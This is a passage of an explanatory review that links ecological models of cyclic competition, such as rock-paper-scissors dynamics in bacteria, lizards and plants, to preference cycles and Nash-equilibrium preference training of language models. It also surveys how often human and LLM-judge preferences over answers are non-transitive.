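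Each period of dominance therefore lasts about 2.5 times as long as the one before. After ten changes of dominant species, it lasts about 9,500 times as long as at the start, and the other species have become extremely rare. The periods lengthen in this way whenever α + β is greater than 2 and one of the two is less than 1. If the sum is below 2, all three species settle at equal populations. If α and β are both above 1, whichever species gets far enough ahead permanently excludes the others.

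In the equations, no species ever disappears, because a population can be any positive number, however small. Jaramillo and colleagues note that in reality the smaller populations would fall below one individual after a few cycles. *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity* (Barendregt and Thomas, 2021) quotes May and Leonard's own description of the behavior as biologically "nonsense".

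Sources differ on how quickly extinction would follow. Szolnoki and colleagues give a time proportional to population size, while *Global attractors and extinction dynamics of cyclically competing species* (2013) gives a time proportional to the logarithm of population size. The logarithm fits the calculation above better, because the time an exponentially shrinking population takes to reach one individual grows with the logarithm of its starting size. In that case, increasing the population from a thousand to a million would only double the time to extinction.

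A steady supply of rare species can prevent this. *Limit Cycles in Competition Communities* (Gilpin, 1975) found that immigration, or anything else that prevents extinction, turns the lengthening cycle into a regular one. Mutation from one species to another has a similar effect. In a version of the model where killing and reproduction both occur at a rate of 1, the critical mutation rate is 1/24, or about 4%, according to a formula from Szolnoki and colleagues. The three species coexist at steady, equal levels above that rate and settle into a regular cycle below it. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (Toupo and Strogatz, 2015) also found this regular cycle in the replicator equation.

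### Tournaments with many species

*A competitive network theory of species diversity* (Allesina and Levine, 2011) extended these ideas from three species to any number. It represents each species as a point and connects every pair with an arrow from the inferior competitor to the superior one. If all the species need only light, the best competitor for light beats all the others. But if they also need water, nitrogen and phosphorus, different resources can determine the winner in different pairs, and the arrows can form loops.

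Game theory then gives the equilibrium density of every species. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find the mixture that no species beats on average, without simulating the competition. Any species with zero probability in that mixture dies out.

The model allows a great deal of diversity. If the outcome for each pair is random, the probability that exactly k of n species survive is

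C(n, k) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ for odd k, and zero for even k

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k species from n. With ten species, the chance that five survive is 49%, the chances of three and seven are 23% each, and the chance that one species excludes all the rest is only 2%. On average, half the species survive, however many there are at the start. According to UC Santa Barbara, two limiting resources are enough to reach this level if an advantage in one always comes with a disadvantage in the other. The restriction to odd numbers disappears when the model distributes resources unevenly, as in nature.

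Elections produce much less diversity than random tournaments. Three species in a random tournament form a cycle 25% of the time, but three answers ranked at random by three labelers do so only 5.6% of the time. With 21 species, an average of 10.5 would survive, whereas maximal lotteries in the election simulations described earlier used fewer than four of 21 options. The contests in a random tournament are independent, but voters with consistent rankings link them, since anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The survival of half the species in a random tournament is therefore a poor guide to how many answers an NLHF equilibrium would contain.

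Diversity that depends on a loop is also fragile. If rock disappears, scissors eliminate paper and only scissors remain. In the running example, B is the rarest answer, with only 14% of the equilibrium, but without it C eliminates A, the most common answer, and takes everything. Allesina warns that rare species, which are the most likely to die out by chance, may be the ones that hold an ecosystem together.

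Strong competitors can also coexist without cycles. In the simulated communities of *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, cycles became less common as the number of species increased.

### Species and voting options

*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* connects these models to voting. The resources in Allesina and Levine's model are like voters, because each one ranks all the species. The equilibrium densities are a maximal lottery, which can be computed from a table of majorities in the same way for species as for candidates.

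The two calculations count wins differently. Allesina and Levine assume that the superior species always replaces the inferior one, so only the direction of each arrow matters. This corresponds to the majority payoff described earlier, which gives each answer in the running example one third. The forest model with probabilities Hᵢⱼ accounts for the size of each advantage, as NLHF does.

Voters can carry out the same process with an urn of balls, each labeled with the name of an option. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls and relabels the one with the option they like less to match the other. Occasionally someone gives a random ball a random label, which acts as mutation. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* proves that the contents of the urn stay close to a maximal lottery most of the time if mutation is rare enough and the urn is large enough. If the whole electorate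 votes on each pair instead, only the direction of each majority matters, as in Allesina and Levine's model.

In one simulation, the urn started with 5,000 balls, all with the same label, and the voters' preferences formed a symmetric cycle. With a mutation rate of 4%, the urn approached one third of each option and then stayed close to that mix most of the time.

Without mutation, one label eventually fills the urn permanently. Likewise, one species would eventually take over the populations that Allesina and Levine simulated. Their populations of 25,000 individuals kept fluctuating around the equilibrium only because the simulations ended before chance could eliminate all but one species. If mutation is too rare for the size of the urn, a single label still fills it most of the time.

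### Competition between neighbors

In all these models, any individual can meet any other. Reichenbach and colleagues instead placed individuals on a square grid, where they can interact only with their four nearest neighbors. Species A can kill B, B can kill C, and C can kill A. Each kill leaves an empty site into which a neighbor can reproduce. Individuals can also move to an empty neighboring site or swap places with a neighbor.

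When individuals move little, each species forms patches that advance into the territory of the species it beats, while the species that beats it follows behind. The patches form rotating spirals, and all three species survive. The width of the spirals increases in proportion to the square root of mobility. At high enough mobility, the spirals outgrow the grid and only one species survives.

Reichenbach and colleagues measured mobility as the fraction of the grid an individual explores per unit of time. With equal rates of killing and reproduction, the threshold mobility was about 0.00045, or 18 sites on a 200 by 200 grid. As grid size increased, the probability of extinction within the time they tested fell toward zero below this threshold and rose toward one above it.

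Even below the threshold, coexistence is not permanent. According to *Global attractors and extinction dynamics of cyclically competing species*, the spirals can delay extinction by orders of magnitude, but random fluctuations eventually destroy them. Szolnoki and colleagues also describe spatial models in which adding enough shortcuts between distant sites makes the populations fluctuate so widely that two species always die out.

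### Contests among three or more

Ecologists call interactions *higher-order* when they cannot be reduced to separate pairs. Jacopo Grilli and colleagues changed the forest model in 2017 so that three seeds, instead of two, compete for each gap. The equilibrium can stay the same, as SciVideos shows, but the populations now spiral inward to it from any starting mixture that includes every species in the equilibrium.

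Rock-paper-scissors shows why. Let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. With three seeds, the sum of the species' growth rates is

r² + p² + s² − rp − ps − sr

This is positive unless all three shares are equal. So the product of the shares, which stayed constant when seeds competed in pairs, rises until it reaches its maximum at one third each. In a finite forest, chance still eventually eliminates all but one species, though three-way contests can delay this.

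*Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that higher-order interactions can destabilize coexistence as well as support it, and that their apparent importance depends on how a modeler scales them. Under one common scaling, they weaken as the number of species rises.

Higher-order interactions can even create a cycle among species whose pairwise contests form a hierarchy. *Higher‐Order Interactions Can Promote Coexistence by Rewiring Intransitivities Into Competitive Networks* (Hajian‐Forooshani, Perfecto and colleagues, 2026) models ants on citrus trees in Puerto Rico, using field data to estimate how often each species displaces another. By these estimates, the fire ant *Solenopsis* beats every other species, *Wasmannia* comes second, and *Monomorium* ranks lower. But parasitic flies attack *Solenopsis* and make it a weaker competitor.

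The team could not measure the strength of this effect systematically on the trees, so they assumed it in the model. As they increased it, *Monomorium* was the first species to overtake *Solenopsis*. *Solenopsis* still beat *Wasmannia*, and *Wasmannia* still beat *Monomorium*, so the three formed a cycle. In simulations on a grid, all three coexisted over part of the intermediate range of strengths. *Solenopsis* took over when the flies' effect was weak, and *Wasmannia* did when it was very strong.

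The order of the reversals matters because if *Wasmannia* had overtaken *Solenopsis* first, the two would only have exchanged places at the top of the hierarchy. Weakening a dominant competitor creates a cycle only if a lower-ranked species overtakes it while it still beats a species ranked between them.

### From species to answers

*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* compares species with voting options, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues equate maximal lotteries with the NLHF equilibrium. Together, these results suggest treating a language model's answers as species and each answer's probability as its share of the population. This extension, including the table below, is an inference, since the ecological papers study only organisms.

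| What helps species coexist | Counterpart in a single trained model |
|---|---|
| A cycle among the strongest competitors | Cyclic majorities among the strongest answers |
| Success that depends on which species are common | Comparing answers with the policy's own current answers |
| The presence of every species in the loop | A starting model that gives every answer in the cycle often enough for training to sample it |
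| A large population | Partial: a large number of sampled answers per prompt |
| Mutation or immigration | Partial: a KL penalty toward a varied reference policy |
| Payoffs that produce an inward spiral | None in the preference function, which always has s = 1 |
| Contests among three or more | None in pairwise comparisons, though people could compare more answers at once |
| Local competition | None |
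| An enemy that weakens the dominant species | None in standard RLHF or NLHF |

A KL penalty helps rare answers much as mutation helps rare species. With τ = 0.01, an answer that has fallen to a thousandth of its reference probability gains the equivalent of about 7 percentage points in win rate, more than C's 5-point margin over A. Unlike mutation, which can reintroduce an extinct species, the penalty cannot bring back an answer that supervised tuning has removed.

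A policy has no counterpart to space because it has a single distribution for each prompt, in which every answer competes with every other. Different prompts are not like neighboring patches, since a holiday recommendation cannot spread into the answers to a mathematics problem. Separately trained models could act as patches, but a patch usually contains mostly one species, so someone who used only one model would still see little variety.

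A developer could more easily add an artificial enemy by penalizing whichever answer the model gives most often, much like the proposal described earlier to divide each outcome's reward by its probability. Such a penalty could produce a mixture of answers even if people's preferences contained no cycle.

Timing also matters more for a model than for a forest. A forest whose populations follow a closed orbit keeps all its species, and each becomes common in turn. A developer releases a model at one point in training, and if its policy is following a May–Leonard cycle, that model will almost always give the same answer. Averaging the policy over time would recover the equilibrium from a closed orbit, but not from a May–Leonard cycle, whose averages never settle because each period of dominance outweighs all the earlier ones.

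## Laboratory and field tests of cyclic competition

Benjamin Kerr and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested the models of cyclic competition in 2002 with three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain produces colicin, a toxin that kills the sensitive strain but not the resistant one. Stanford's news release about the study, *'Rock-paper-scissors' preserves biodiversity in bacterial neighborhoods*, explains how the three form a cycle. Colicin enters a cell through a surface molecule that also lets in nutrients. Resistant bacteria have an altered version of this molecule, so they absorb less food and grow more slowly than sensitive ones. But they grow faster than the producers, because carrying the toxin genes slows the producers' growth.

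When the strains grew in pairs in liquid for a day, the resistant strain doubled 59% as many times as the sensitive strain, but 91% more times than the producer.

The team grew all three strains together in shaken flasks and on plates. Every day they pressed each plate onto velvet, then pressed a fresh plate onto the velvet, which transferred some of the bacteria and kept their spatial pattern. For a third treatment, they pressed the plate several times at different angles to scramble the pattern.

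After a week, or about 66 generations, all three strains were still abundant on the undisturbed plates. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. Mixing had exposed sensitive bacteria everywhere to the toxin, and once the sensitive bacteria were gone, the resistant strain outgrew the producer. The strains had the same cyclic relationship in every treatment, so a cycle was not enough to keep all three alive. A language model's policy has no counterpart to space, so it is more like the flask than the undisturbed plate.

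Even the result on the undisturbed plates covers only a week. The team stopped then because many sensitive bacteria had mutated into resistant ones, which changed the competition. The balance also appears lopsided in nature. Surveys of *E. coli* from mammals' guts found that 10% to 50% of strains produced a colicin and 50% to 90% were resistant, while fewer than 5% were sensitive.

### When the weakest strain wins

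In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains*, Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020) ran a longer experiment with three strains they had engineered. They argued that seven days was too short to show whether a cycle can maintain diversity, especially if some strains have a larger advantage than others. The strains, Red, Green and Blue, each produced a different toxin and were immune to their own toxin and one other. Red killed Green, Green killed Blue, and Blue killed Red. All three grew at similar rates, so any differences in competitive strength came from the toxins.

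When the strains competed in pairs on plates, Red eliminated Green in less than five days, Green eliminated Blue in six, and Blue eliminated Red in seven. Blue was therefore the weakest killer, yet it took over the plate at four of the five starting densities when all three strains started in equal numbers. At the remaining density, a small patch of Green happened to survive Red's initial attack, and all three strains lasted the full 30 days.

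Blue might have won because it killed Red, the strongest killer, rather than because its own toxin was weak. To distinguish these explanations, Liao and colleagues reversed the cycle by exchanging the extra immunity genes. Each strain kept its toxin, but Red now killed Blue, Blue killed Green, and Green killed Red. If the strain that killed the strongest killer always won, Green should have taken over, but Blue won again.

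A weak toxin helps the strain that makes it because the strain it kills survives long enough to eliminate the third. In the original cycle, Blue killed Red so slowly that Red had time to wipe out Green, the only strain that could kill Blue. Blue could then eliminate Red. This agrees with the "law of the weakest" from the mathematical models, although Liao and colleagues ran most of their plate experiments only once at each density.

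Their computer simulations show that the weakest strain doesn't always win. They kept the strongest and weakest toxins fixed and varied the intermediate one, running 100 simulations for each setting. When the intermediate toxin was nearly as strong as the strongest, the weakest strain won. When it was nearly as weak as the weakest, the intermediate strain usually won. Between these extremes, all three strains could coexist in unequal proportions for the roughly 170 days simulated. The strongest strain never won when the strains started evenly distributed, but it could win when they started in concentric rings with the strongest in the center, shielded from the strain that kills it.

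### Lizards with three mating strategies

The best-known animal example is the side-blotched lizard of western North America, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and control large territories with many females, which they can take from blue males. Blue males guard their mates closely, which keeps yellow males away. Yellow males hold no territory and sneak into other males' territories, which works best against orange males because they have too much ground to watch. Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, modeled this competition using estimates from field data. It was the first known rock-paper-scissors game in nature. Each type does well when the type it beats is common and badly when the type that beats it is common, and their proportions rise and fall over the years. According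 to UC Santa Cruz, a European lizard plays almost the same game.

For decades, researchers modeled the three types as products of three versions of one gene. *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) found only two versions in the DNA of 109 males. All 44 orange males had two copies of the orange version, while 42 of the 45 blue males and 16 of the 20 yellow males had at least one copy of the blue version. This makes yellow males genetically similar to blue males.

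Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue version becomes yellow if he can't get a territory. Some yellow males turn blue late in the breeding season, typically when a territory becomes available. Field surveys over 14 years fit this account, which predicts that blue and yellow males become common in the same years.

The DNA also suggests that the two versions have coexisted for a very long time. Genetic diversity in this region is about ten times the average elsewhere in the genome, as expected if selection had preserved both versions. The evidence that cyclic competition can sustain variety over many generations is therefore stronger for the lizards than for the bacteria.

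But the cycle is not the only thing that helps the types coexist. In simulations by Corl and colleagues, they coexisted more reliably with two gene versions and flexible development than with three gene versions, probably because yellow males can reappear after a year with none as long as the blue version survives. A language model has no similar way to recover an answer that has dropped out of its samples, unless related answers lead training back to it.

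### Surveys of plant communities

Individual examples don't show how common cycles are. The introduction to *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* describes cycles as apparently rare in animals, more common in plants and widespread in microbes, but the evidence for plants conflicts.

In 2015, Santiago Soliveres and colleagues concluded that cyclic competition is widespread in plant communities and maintains their species richness. *Intransitive competition is common across five major taxonomic groups* (Soliveres and colleagues, 2018) extended the claim beyond plants and found that cycles can weaken in fertile conditions.

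Godoy, Stouffer and colleagues (2017), in *Intransitivity is infrequent and fails to promote annual plant coexistence*, object to the method of the 2015 study, which inferred competitive outcomes from species' abundances at different sites. The method left out *niche differences*, which exist when each species competes more with its own kind than with other species, for example because they need different resources. Two species with a large enough niche difference can coexist without any cycle, so the method cannot show which mechanism is responsible for the observed diversity.

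Godoy and colleagues measured competition among 18 annual species in a California grassland by sowing each species among different densities of each competitor and recording how many seeds the plants produced. They used the results to predict which combinations of species could coexist.

The 18 species form 816 possible groups of three. Between 15% and 19% of the classifiable groups were cyclic, depending on the rule used to decide which species in a pair was superior. If the winner of each pair were random, 25% would be cyclic.

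Cycles also did little to help species coexist. An equilibrium with all three species present existed for 3 of the 126 cyclic groups and 7 of the 690 hierarchical ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 261,972 possible combinations of three or more species, only 13 had an equilibrium with every species present. In four of those 13, the equilibrium was stable, and only one of the four contained a cycle. When Godoy and colleagues removed the niche differences from the model, no combination of three or more species could coexist, cyclic or not.

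They attribute the weakness of the cycles to unequal advantages between competing species. A cycle stabilizes a community best when each species beats the next by a similar amount. In the grassland, the stronger species' advantage ranged from a factor of 1.03 in the most even pair to about 65,000 in the most lopsided.

This study may underestimate cycles because it covers one year in a fairly uniform plot. A more varied environment would limit growth in more ways, which makes cycles more likely, but it would also create more niche differences, so cycles would not necessarily be more important. The study also predicts coexistence from a model rather than following the mixed communities over time.

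*The effects of intransitive competition on coexistence* (2017) found in simulations that cycles can stabilize or destabilize a community, depending on their length and arrangement. Stouffer, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) studied annual plants whose populations rise and fall in cycles, and found that one of six pairs of species could coexist in this way, but only in open conditions.

### Hierarchies on the seabed

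Bryozoans are small animals that live in colonies on underwater rocks and compete for space by growing over each other. *Competitive hierarchies in bryozoan assemblages mitigate network instability* (Koch, Neutel and colleagues, 2023) recorded these contests in 30 Arctic and Antarctic communities of 5 to 11 species each. Every community had a clear ranking, in which each species beat most or all of those below it.

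The team estimated how much energy each species lost to each of the others and used a mathematical model to test whether the communities were stable. None of them was stable, because after a small disturbance the populations would move further from their starting point. Shuffling the strengths of the interactions, which destroyed the hierarchy, made the communities even less stable, so the hierarchy had reduced the instability.

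The explanation involves a feedback loop in which one species' decline lets its competitor grow and push it down further. The loop's strength depends on the product of the two species' effects on each other. Two equal effects of 0.5 have a product of 0.25, while a strong effect of 0.9 and a weak one of 0.1 have a product of 0.09. A hierarchy pairs strong effects with weak ones, so it keeps these loops weak. It also weakens longer loops through several species.

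For these results, Koch and colleagues had to assume that the observed populations were near equilibrium, and they chose how much energy winning, losing or drawing a contest uses. Changing those energy values did not make any of the communities stable.

The communities remain diverse because drifting ice scrapes the rocks and opens gaps, where species that lose most contests can settle before stronger competitors arrive. Hajian‐Forooshani and colleagues suggest that outside pressure also matters for the ants in Puerto Rico, where changes in the effect of parasitic flies may move the community back and forth between two hierarchies.

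### Coexistence without loops

Recent experiments with microbes give the clearest evidence that communities can stay diverse with few or no cycles. In *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, Guim Aguadé-Gorgorió and Sonia Kéfi discuss laboratory communities in which many species live together stably. When researchers grew the same species two at a time, as many as 60% to 70% of the pairs failed to coexist. Rock-paper-scissors loops could have explained how these species lived together, but in several of the experiments they made up only 0% to 0.3% of the groups of three species in which no pair could coexist.

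Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi asked whether ordinary competition between pairs could produce this pattern. Their model has the same form as May and Leonard's, with many species and a different strength for each interaction:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (1 − xᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the population of species i relative to the size it would reach alone, and the sum is over all other species. A negative Aᵢⱼ means species j harms species i. If Aᵢⱼ is below −1, species j can keep species i out when no other species are present.

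A third species can change this outcome without any cycle. Suppose species X harms species Y with a strength of 1.2, and nothing else directly affects Y. When X is alone, its population is 1, so Y's growth rate when rare is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and Y dies out. If species Z is added, and X and Z harm each other with a strength of 0.5, they settle at populations of 2/3 each. Y's growth rate when rare is then 1 − 1.2 × 2/3 = 0.2, so Y survives because Z has reduced X's population.

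In larger communities, such indirect effects run through long chains of species. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi ran 100 simulations for each combination of average interaction strength and variability, each starting with 80 species and random interactions. Where competition was strong and varied enough, most of the stable communities contained at least one pair that could not have coexisted alone. In a community of ten species, up to 60% of the pairs could be of this kind, about the same as in the experiments.

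Indirect effects can also make pairwise experiments misleading. In these simulated communities, about half of the net effects between species were positive, even though the species competed. Predictions were also sensitive to measurement error. In one test with errors of about 10%, only about half of the combinations predicted to coexist did so, and in more sensitive communities 15% did.

As communities in the random version of the model grow, the share of loops approaches the 25% of a random tournament, far above what researchers observed in experiments. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi therefore tried versions with built-in hierarchies, including one in which species compete for a single resource but also feed on each other's waste. These versions produced similar coexistence with far fewer loops. They had no measurements to support the settings of the waste-feeding version, so it shows only a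 possible mechanism. In very small communities, they found that loops are common and necessary for this kind of coexistence. They do not claim that indirect effects alone explain natural diversity.

### Why answers depend more on cycles than species do

Cycles can sustain diversity under particular conditions, such as limited mixing or similar strengths. But many ecological communities are diverse for other reasons, most of which are absent from a preference game.

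Two species can coexist if each harms itself more than it harms the other. Two answers could coexist this way only if each did better against the other than against a copy of itself. An answer wins 50% of the time against its copy, so each would have to beat the other more than 50% of the time, which is impossible because their win rates against each other add up to 100%.

Unless there is a cycle, one answer cannot keep another in the equilibrium by beating its rival either. In the three-species example, Z could protect Y only because X and Z could coexist. Without a cycle or a tie, a Condorcet winner takes all the probability. An ecosystem with few cycles can therefore still be diverse, while the NLHF equilibrium without a penalty cannot.

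A KL penalty does limit how common each answer becomes, because the penalty for giving an answer rises as it becomes more common relative to the reference policy. But RLHF can use the same penalty, so only cycles among the strongest answers can give NLHF an advantage that a stronger penalty in RLHF could not match.

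## How often preferences over answers form cycles

Without a KL penalty, NLHF gives varied answers only when no answer is a Condorcet winner. Papers on preference training tend to assume that such cases are common. For example, *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) states that human preferences "often exhibit non-transitive patterns" and cites two earlier papers. Cycles are uncommon in elections, where researchers have searched for them most thoroughly. For language models' answers, most of the available rates come from studies that use other language models as judges, and noise could explain many of the reported cycles.

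### Inconsistent people, inconsistent majorities and noise

A single person can have cyclic preferences. Suppose a reader chooses the more accurate of two answers, but goes by style when their accuracy scores differ by only one point. Answers A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1 for accuracy and 1, 2 and 3 for style. The reader prefers B to A and C to B for their style, but A to C for its accuracy. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this pattern in 1969 in choices between gambles. If most readers compare answers this way, majority preferences form a cycle even though these readers agree with each other, and the NLHF mixture does not represent different groups of people.

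Majorities can also form a cycle when every person is consistent. The theorems of Liu and colleagues concern only these cycles.

Noise alone can produce apparent cycles and make prompts appear to have no Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair of answers, and a different person judges each pair. The three comparisons among three answers have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles, so 25% of triples look cyclic. With eight answers, the chance that one of them beats the other seven is 8 × (1/2)⁷, or about 6%, so about 94% of prompts would appear to have no Condorcet winner.

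Collecting more judgments helps if there are real majorities to find. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer A to C, so there is no cycle. If the measured majority is correct with probability q on each pair, the chance of an apparent cycle is

q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q)

With one judgment per pair, q is 0.55 and the chance of a cycle is 25%, about the same as if the judgments were random. The chance falls to 13% with 101 judgments per pair and to less than 0.1% with 1,001.

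If judges rank the answers at random, their majority preferences can form a cycle however large the panel is. With three answers, the probability of a cycle rises from 5.6% with three judges to about 9% with a very large panel. With ten answers, a very large panel has no Condorcet winner (an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others) about 49% of the time.

### Elections and polls

Liu and colleagues found cycles in 6% of randomly generated electorates with three options. That rate is only a baseline, because real voters share information, parties and values.

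Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 survey, *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox*, collected 37 studies covering 265 elections, of which 25 (9.4%) had cycles. The true rate may be lower, because researchers have more reason to write about an election with a cycle than about one without.

Andrew Myers, who runs an online service for ranked polls, avoided this problem in 2024 by analyzing more than 10,000 nonpolitical polls from the service. About 17% of polls with at least ten voters had no Condorcet winner, but only about 2% of those with at least 100 voters did. The drop suggests that chance produced most of the cases in small polls, some of which may have been ties.

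These polls resemble open-ended prompts in that people use them to choose things like books and restaurants. But voters choose from a short list that someone has already picked, whereas a language model can propose hundreds of ideas.

### Human comparisons of answers

To observe a cycle in people's preferences, researchers need at least three answers to the same prompt, a comparison of every pair, and many judges for each comparison. Large preference datasets usually lack at least one of these.

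*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Nearly all of them come from a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one, the dataset records that people prefer the later one. Because each score is a single number, preferences inferred this way cannot form a cycle, even if the voters' own preferences do.

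Another of its sources is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and vote between two models' answers. Each prompt gets only two answers, so the votes can reveal cycles between models but not between answers. For example, if people rank three models' answers A > B > C on one prompt, B > C > A on another and C > A > B on a third, the models form a cycle overall although no single prompt has one. Averaging over prompts can also hide cycles that exist on individual prompts.

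A collection of 4,030 jokes comes closer to what is needed, since five people judged each pair. But each joke appears in only 14 pairs, and five judges are too few to tell real cycles from chance. Even if the jokes had a strict order and 60% of people preferred the better joke in every pair, five judges per pair would produce apparent cycles in 22% of triples.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model to judge answers in place of people, which makes it easy to compare every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) tested judges on answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. Gupta and Kumar (*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, 2026) compared summaries of the same document. Yu, Liu and colleagues (*ELSPR*, 2025) looked for inconsistent judgments to remove them from training data. Jahan and colleagues also tested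 three judges on their long answers.

| Study | Judge | Order and ties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Average of both orders; 47.5% to 52.5% counts as a tie | 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Average of both orders; no ties | 0.25% to 2.9% of instructions |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models | Three queries per pair; no ties | 0.8% to 4.1% of triples, for coherence |
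| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 | Majority of three queries | 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Opposite verdicts in the two orders count as a tie | 68% of answers |

The rates vary so much mainly because the studies count different things. When Xu and colleagues allow ties, they also count cases where A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses a similar definition. These cases are inconsistent with a single ranking, but they do not form a cycle.

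Including ties matters most for weak judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo had rates of 21% to 23% with ties and at most 2% without them. It usually chose an answer because of its position in the prompt, so averaging over the two orders gave results near 50%, which counted as ties.

The 68% figure is a share of answers, not of triples. Yu and colleagues draw an arrow from the loser to the winner of each pair, and arrows in both directions for a tie. They count the answers in groups of three or more where following the arrows can lead from any answer to any other, unless they all tie. If A beats B and both tie with C, all three answers count as non-transitive. A judge who is merely unsure about close pairs can therefore produce a very high share of non-transitive answers.

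Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable when one answer wins both of its comparisons, because the remaining comparison cannot complete a cycle. If they left those triples out of the total, a judge who guessed would have a cycle rate of 50% instead of 25%, and their figures would be about twice as high as under the usual definition.

With only three answers, a cycle exists exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. The rates of 0.25% to 2.9% therefore measure how often a Condorcet winner is missing, which is what matters for NLHF, though only for GPT-4-Turbo and sets of three. The highest rate comes from three models of similar strength, where 23 of the 805 instructions produced a cycle. For 22 of those 23, swapping the order of two answers changed at least one verdict. Of the 217 instructions where order never affected the verdict, only one had a cycle.

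The instructions to the judge also affect the rate. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning before choosing, the order of the answers changed fewer of its verdicts, but the number of non-transitive cases rose from 23 to 47. It rose to 139 when the judge also had a checklist and could declare ties.

Cycles matter more with larger sets of answers. Gupta and Kumar compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Few triples were cyclic, but between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. The share of documents without a Condorcet winner cannot be higher than this and is probably much lower. If eight summaries contain exactly one cyclic triple, its members must be neighbors in the ranking, so it has six possible places. Only a cycle in the top three places prevents a Condorcet winner. If all six places were equally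 likely and no document had more than one cycle, about 6% to 11% of documents would have no winner. Documents with many cycles would raise the figure. In the worst document, 30% of triples were cyclic, more than guessing would produce on average.

### Signs of structure in judges' cycles

Researchers disagree about whether cycles in judges' preferences are errors. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes a way to remove them and assumes that they come mostly from random mistakes, but acknowledges that real cycles can arise when one answer is more accurate and another more creative. Gupta and Kumar found that removing cycles did not consistently bring rankings closer to people's, and described the violations of transitivity as sparse noise.

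Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) make the best case that inconsistent choices have structure in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks, using four versions of the prompt and showing each pair in both orders. In nearly every case, the models' choices were less consistent than choices based on a single ranking with random noise would be, even when the prompt and order stayed the same.

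They tested for a weaker kind of inconsistency than a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time to pass. A result of 60% fails, even though A still beats both of the others and so there is no cycle. For jokes, the average shortfall was about 1 to 6 percentage points larger than noise alone would produce. The test does not show how many items were in cycles, but some were. In a task about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

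Chawla and colleagues explain the inconsistency by supposing that a model switches between several consistent rankings, like an electorate with several groups of voters. A mixture of rankings often predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking did, but for jokes it helped little or not at all. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also reports that models' moral choices often fit no single ranking of values, even when the order of presentation is balanced.

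These results matter to a developer who uses a language model as the preference function, because the NLHF equilibrium depends on the cycles in that model's preferences, whether or not people share them. The resulting policy may be more varied, but that variety does not necessarily reflect human disagreement.

A preference network trained on human comparisons has the same problem. PairRM, a widely used example, reads two answers together and can produce cycles that were not in its training data. Tests with artificial cycles show only that a network can represent them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which introduced a network called the General Preference Model, builds test sets of 216 to 363 items by choosing triples of answers and changing the criterion from one comparison to the next. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The number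 of such triples doesn't show how often people using one overall standard would form a cycle.

### The spinning top

Cycles among mediocre answers do not make the equilibrium a mixture. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) report that most cycles in competitive games are among mediocre players. They tested about 1,000 computer players in each of several games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a very small board.

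To find where the cycles were, they calculated the equilibrium among all the players and put those with positive probability in the top group. They then removed that group and repeated the process with the remaining players until none were left. Groups were small among the best and worst players and largest in between, so a plot of group size against skill looks like a spinning top. If the players were answers to a prompt, the top group would be the answers that unpenalized NLHF gives.

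The tip of the top is narrow but can contain more than one strategy, as it did even in small-board Go. Some games do not have this shape. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields, the groups kept growing as strategies got stronger, because a strong player has to mix many different ways of dividing the soldiers.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each player's early moves reveal its strategy, and the player then wins or loses on purpose depending on the opponent's strategy. The proof does not apply to answers to a prompt, because an answer is a fixed text that cannot change in response to the answer it is compared with. It also does not guarantee cycles in single-move games, although some, such as rock-paper-scissors, have them.

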